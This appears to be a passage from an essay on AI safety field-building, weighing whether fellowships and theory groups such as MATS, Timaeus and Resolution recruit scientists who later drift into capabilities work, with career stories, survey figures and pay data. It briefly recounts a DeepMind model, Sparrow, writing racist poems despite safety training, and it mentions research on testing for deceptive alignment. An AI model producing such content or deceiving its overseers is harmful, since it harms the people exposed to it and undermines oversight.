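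A theorist can also stay in safety but stop working on theory. MATS would still count such a theorist as a success, but Resolution gives this risk as a reason for not joining a lab. It thinks even people hired by labs to pursue other approaches struggle to avoid being drawn into more urgent work.

Theorists may not need to join a company to get good models to study. Kidd said that people outside the companies already do excellent interpretability research on models behind the frontier, which are about as capable as earlier frontier models. He thought that research on supervising stronger models needed the latest models more. Much deep learning theory is closer to interpretability in this respect, since theorists often begin with networks far smaller than any commercial model.

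### Some individual careers

The theorists with the clearest practical results were already working with companies. Kaplan's team had OpenAI affiliations when it measured the scaling laws, and Yang listed a Microsoft address on the µP paper. Neither paper contains evidence that a safety programme had trained these theorists, and companies can evidently find physicists and mathematicians without such programmes.

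Safety funding may have contributed earlier and less directly. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argues that efforts to get people working on existential risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies are counted among the results, the commenter thinks, such efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far. On this view, people who had wanted to make AI safe would bear some of the responsibility for Kaplan's work at OpenAI.

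The grantmaker replied that anyone who blames the movement for the labs should also credit it for the many people who now work on catastrophic risks. She thought that without it the world would face the same dangers more blindly and with less time to prepare usefully. She also expected any future acceleration to be much smaller, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons. This last point is convincing for an ordinary engineer, whom a company could easily replace, but less so for the rare theorist with an insight that nobody else was close to.

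Irving moved the other way, working at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK institute. Resolution credits him with an important early role in establishing RLHF and with leading the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. If Nielsen is right about RLHF, Irving contributed a good deal to capabilities before he left. But he also brought the institute detailed knowledge of how companies train models, which few theorists have.

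Irving told 80,000 Hours about a disagreement with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, that they had sketched on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if a model was trained on plenty of good behaviour, that behaviour would carry over when the model was made larger. Irving expected a sharp change once models passed human level, and no existing data could show which way it would go. A later experience at DeepMind made him more sceptical. His team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered the questions politely but readily wrote racist poems.

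Irving suggests there may be an "evaporative cooling effect" in how much people trust generalisation. Presumably he means that doubters leave the companies and those who remain are more optimistic on average. If so, people like him strengthen the nonprofits by leaving, but they also make the companies' plans less likely to be criticised from inside.

Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, which safety funders had supported from the start. Safety money therefore helped pay for a mathematician to spend his career on neural networks, which was the aim of Timaeus's outreach. This has been good for safety research so far, since he went on to co-found Resolution instead of joining an AI company.

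Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the essay on publishing interpretability research, received safety funding twice. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, he began safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, then paused his PhD and joined MATS in early 2023. There he decided that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research to build them. According to MATS, its alumni also co-founded two theory groups, Timaeus and Simplex.

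These careers are known because they went well, and a funder is unlikely to publish a testimonial from a physicist who completed a safety fellowship and then took a job making training cheaper.

### Would scientists turn to AI anyway?

When Timaeus announced itself in 2023, it planned to spend part of its time bringing established scientists into alignment, because the field was short of senior researchers and mentors. It organised conferences and hoped to pilot a course at the University of Melbourne called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety". It acknowledged that this outreach might also speed up progress on AI capabilities, but said that scientists were already starting to think about AI risk on their own as the danger became more visible. It thought the remaining uncertainty was "when they will start to contribute and what they work on".

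MATS has made a similar argument. Its median scholar was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and it believed most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway. That is plausible for machine learning students but less so for a pure mathematician with a secure job. It isn't true of everyone at MATS either. One respondent to the 2024 survey probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% sure that going into it was a good thing.

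Timaeus also concedes in its reply that outreach may affect when scientists start. If AI progress stalls for lack of one good theoretical idea, bringing mathematicians in three years early could end the stall three years early.

How much this matters depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. Suppose a programme recruits 18 mathematicians, of whom 16 work on safety and 2 on capabilities, matching the eight-to-one ratio in the MATS career data. The table counts person-years of work over the next ten years, and its other numbers are invented.

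| | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 160 | 20 |
| Without it, if they turn to AI three years later and divide evenly | 63 | 63 |
| Without it, if they stay in mathematics | 0 | 0 |

If the mathematicians would have turned to AI anyway, the programme adds 97 person-years to safety and removes 43 from capabilities. If they would have stayed in mathematics, it adds 20 to capabilities. The programme may still be worthwhile, but the funder has to estimate how much harm those 20 person-years might do.

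The person who gave the eight-to-one ratio now thinks that one extra safety researcher offsets about 100 extra capabilities researchers, though a figure of ten wouldn't be crazy. Even at ten, a programme could lose ten of every eleven recruits to capabilities work without doing net harm. That sounds far too generous for theory, because the estimate is for median researchers, and the worry about theory is that one exceptional person might find what thousands of others had missed.

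Another commenter pointed out that the ratio also depends on what counts as safety. Some alignment work makes current models behave well, which helps companies sell them, but doesn't solve alignment for much more capable models. The commenter would count people who do this work as "going into capabilities".

A better test of Timaeus's argument would be to follow applicants whom a programme almost accepted. According to the selection analysis, about 2,200 people applied to MATS in 2026, and it made roughly 120 offers. Each group of mentors ranked its applicants and put some on a waiting list. MATS could compare where the last people it accepted and the first it rejected, who were probably similar, were working five years later. If most of the rejected applicants entered AI anyway, and were more likely than the accepted ones to work on capabilities, Timaeus's argument would look strong.

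If 10% of accepted applicants and 15% of rejected ones went into capabilities, the comparison would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS would have to combine many years of applicants or work with other programmes. Even then, the study wouldn't cover someone like Murfet, since people who apply to a safety programme are already interested in AI. To study established scientists, Timaeus could follow those who attend an introductory workshop and compare them with colleagues in the same departments who don't.

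In 2020 and 2023, a team at Coefficient Giving asked a few hundred people what had led them to their current careers. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among their four main influences. This is decent evidence that such programmes affect careers. But the team surveyed people who were already working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it would have missed most people whom a programme had led into capabilities work.

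### Selection, mentoring and promises

MATS tries to reduce losses by choosing people who care about the risks. It has advertised mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety job boards and on forums such as LessWrong. In a comment on another course, Kidd said programmes should select for values as well as technical skill.

Kidd also thinks safety programmes should pay less than technology internships, even if their technical standards are higher, because accepting lower pay is a "costly signal" of a person's values. MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 before summer 2023 so that it could take more people. It later cut the stipend to $30, after 85% of the alumni it surveyed said they would accept that rate. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS offered $15,000 for twelve weeks, or about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week, plus housing, meals and travel.

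Low pay probably puts off people who mainly want money now, but someone planning a well-paid career might gladly accept it for three months. In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni who got past the first round of interviews for a job how the programme had helped. Many said it improved their skills or gave them credentials that employers recognised, both of which would also help with a capabilities job. Low stipends can also exclude a committed person with children or a mortgage.

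Mentors can influence a recruit's values over a longer period than the application process can. In the same survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said this about their peers. The mentors they found most valuable included several safety researchers at frontier labs, who can teach recruits to take the risks seriously but also make it easier for them to get a job at an AI company.

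More secure work outside the companies might do more to keep people. One alumnus told MATS that working on short-term grants had become too stressful, after years of applying for safety jobs. Kidd would like some researchers to have one or two years of unconditional funding so they don't have to write grant applications so soon. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay proposed a kind of insurance for people who leave a job to start a project that brings others into the field. If the project failed and they couldn't find another decent job, they would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. A funder could make a similar offer to mathematicians who give up tenure, and most of them would probably never need it.

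A programme could also ask recruits to promise not to work on capabilities for a few years. MATS, Timaeus and Resolution don't appear to do this. Such a promise would be hard to define and enforce, because many jobs at a frontier lab involve both safety and capabilities work. It might also put off the independent-minded people whom theory groups most need. A narrower promise not to use withheld results at a new employer would be easier to justify. Programmes could also ask everyone to report their employer and role once a year, which would restrict nobody and provide data that funders lack.

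### Resolution's pay and its effect on smaller groups

Resolution pays its researchers "well above nonprofit and academic norms", according to its announcement of the grant, but doesn't match the equity that frontier labs offer. The nonprofit norm in AI safety is fairly high. Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, found that the salaries AI safety and effective altruism organisations declared on American tax forms clustered around $178,000 in 2023. The forms leave out many people who earn less than $100,000, so this figure isn't a typical employee's salary.

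This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kidd's argument for low stipends. MATS uses low stipends to choose among newcomers whose motives it doesn't know, whereas Resolution wants experienced people who could easily get other offers and whose motives are often clear from their work. Higher salaries mean these people give up less money by staying out of the companies. Unlike shares in a lab, salaries also don't give a theorist a personal stake in faster AI progress. But a salary alone won't keep someone who mainly wants money if a company offers shares that might be worth several times as much.

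Higher pay at Resolution will attract people from smaller safety groups as well as from companies. In its launch announcement, Resolution said it wanted the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It warned that this hiring might affect junior researchers as well as the supply of experienced founders, because it didn't plan to hire people who still needed a lot of mentoring.

Junior researchers could also add to spillover. Young theorists who have just learned machine learning may find it easiest to get jobs at companies if their mentors leave small groups for Resolution and Resolution won't take the juniors too. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay thought junior researchers would soon matter less, because perhaps half of those starting in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The grantmaker was more optimistic, and had often seen people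 do useful work within a year of getting involved.

Resolution says it will urge funders to support smaller organisations, and has asked for ideas about creating something like postdoctoral positions for young researchers with their own research plans. It could use some of its regranting budget to fund these positions at groups that still have time to teach, with contracts long enough that young theorists don't have to look for their next job straight away.
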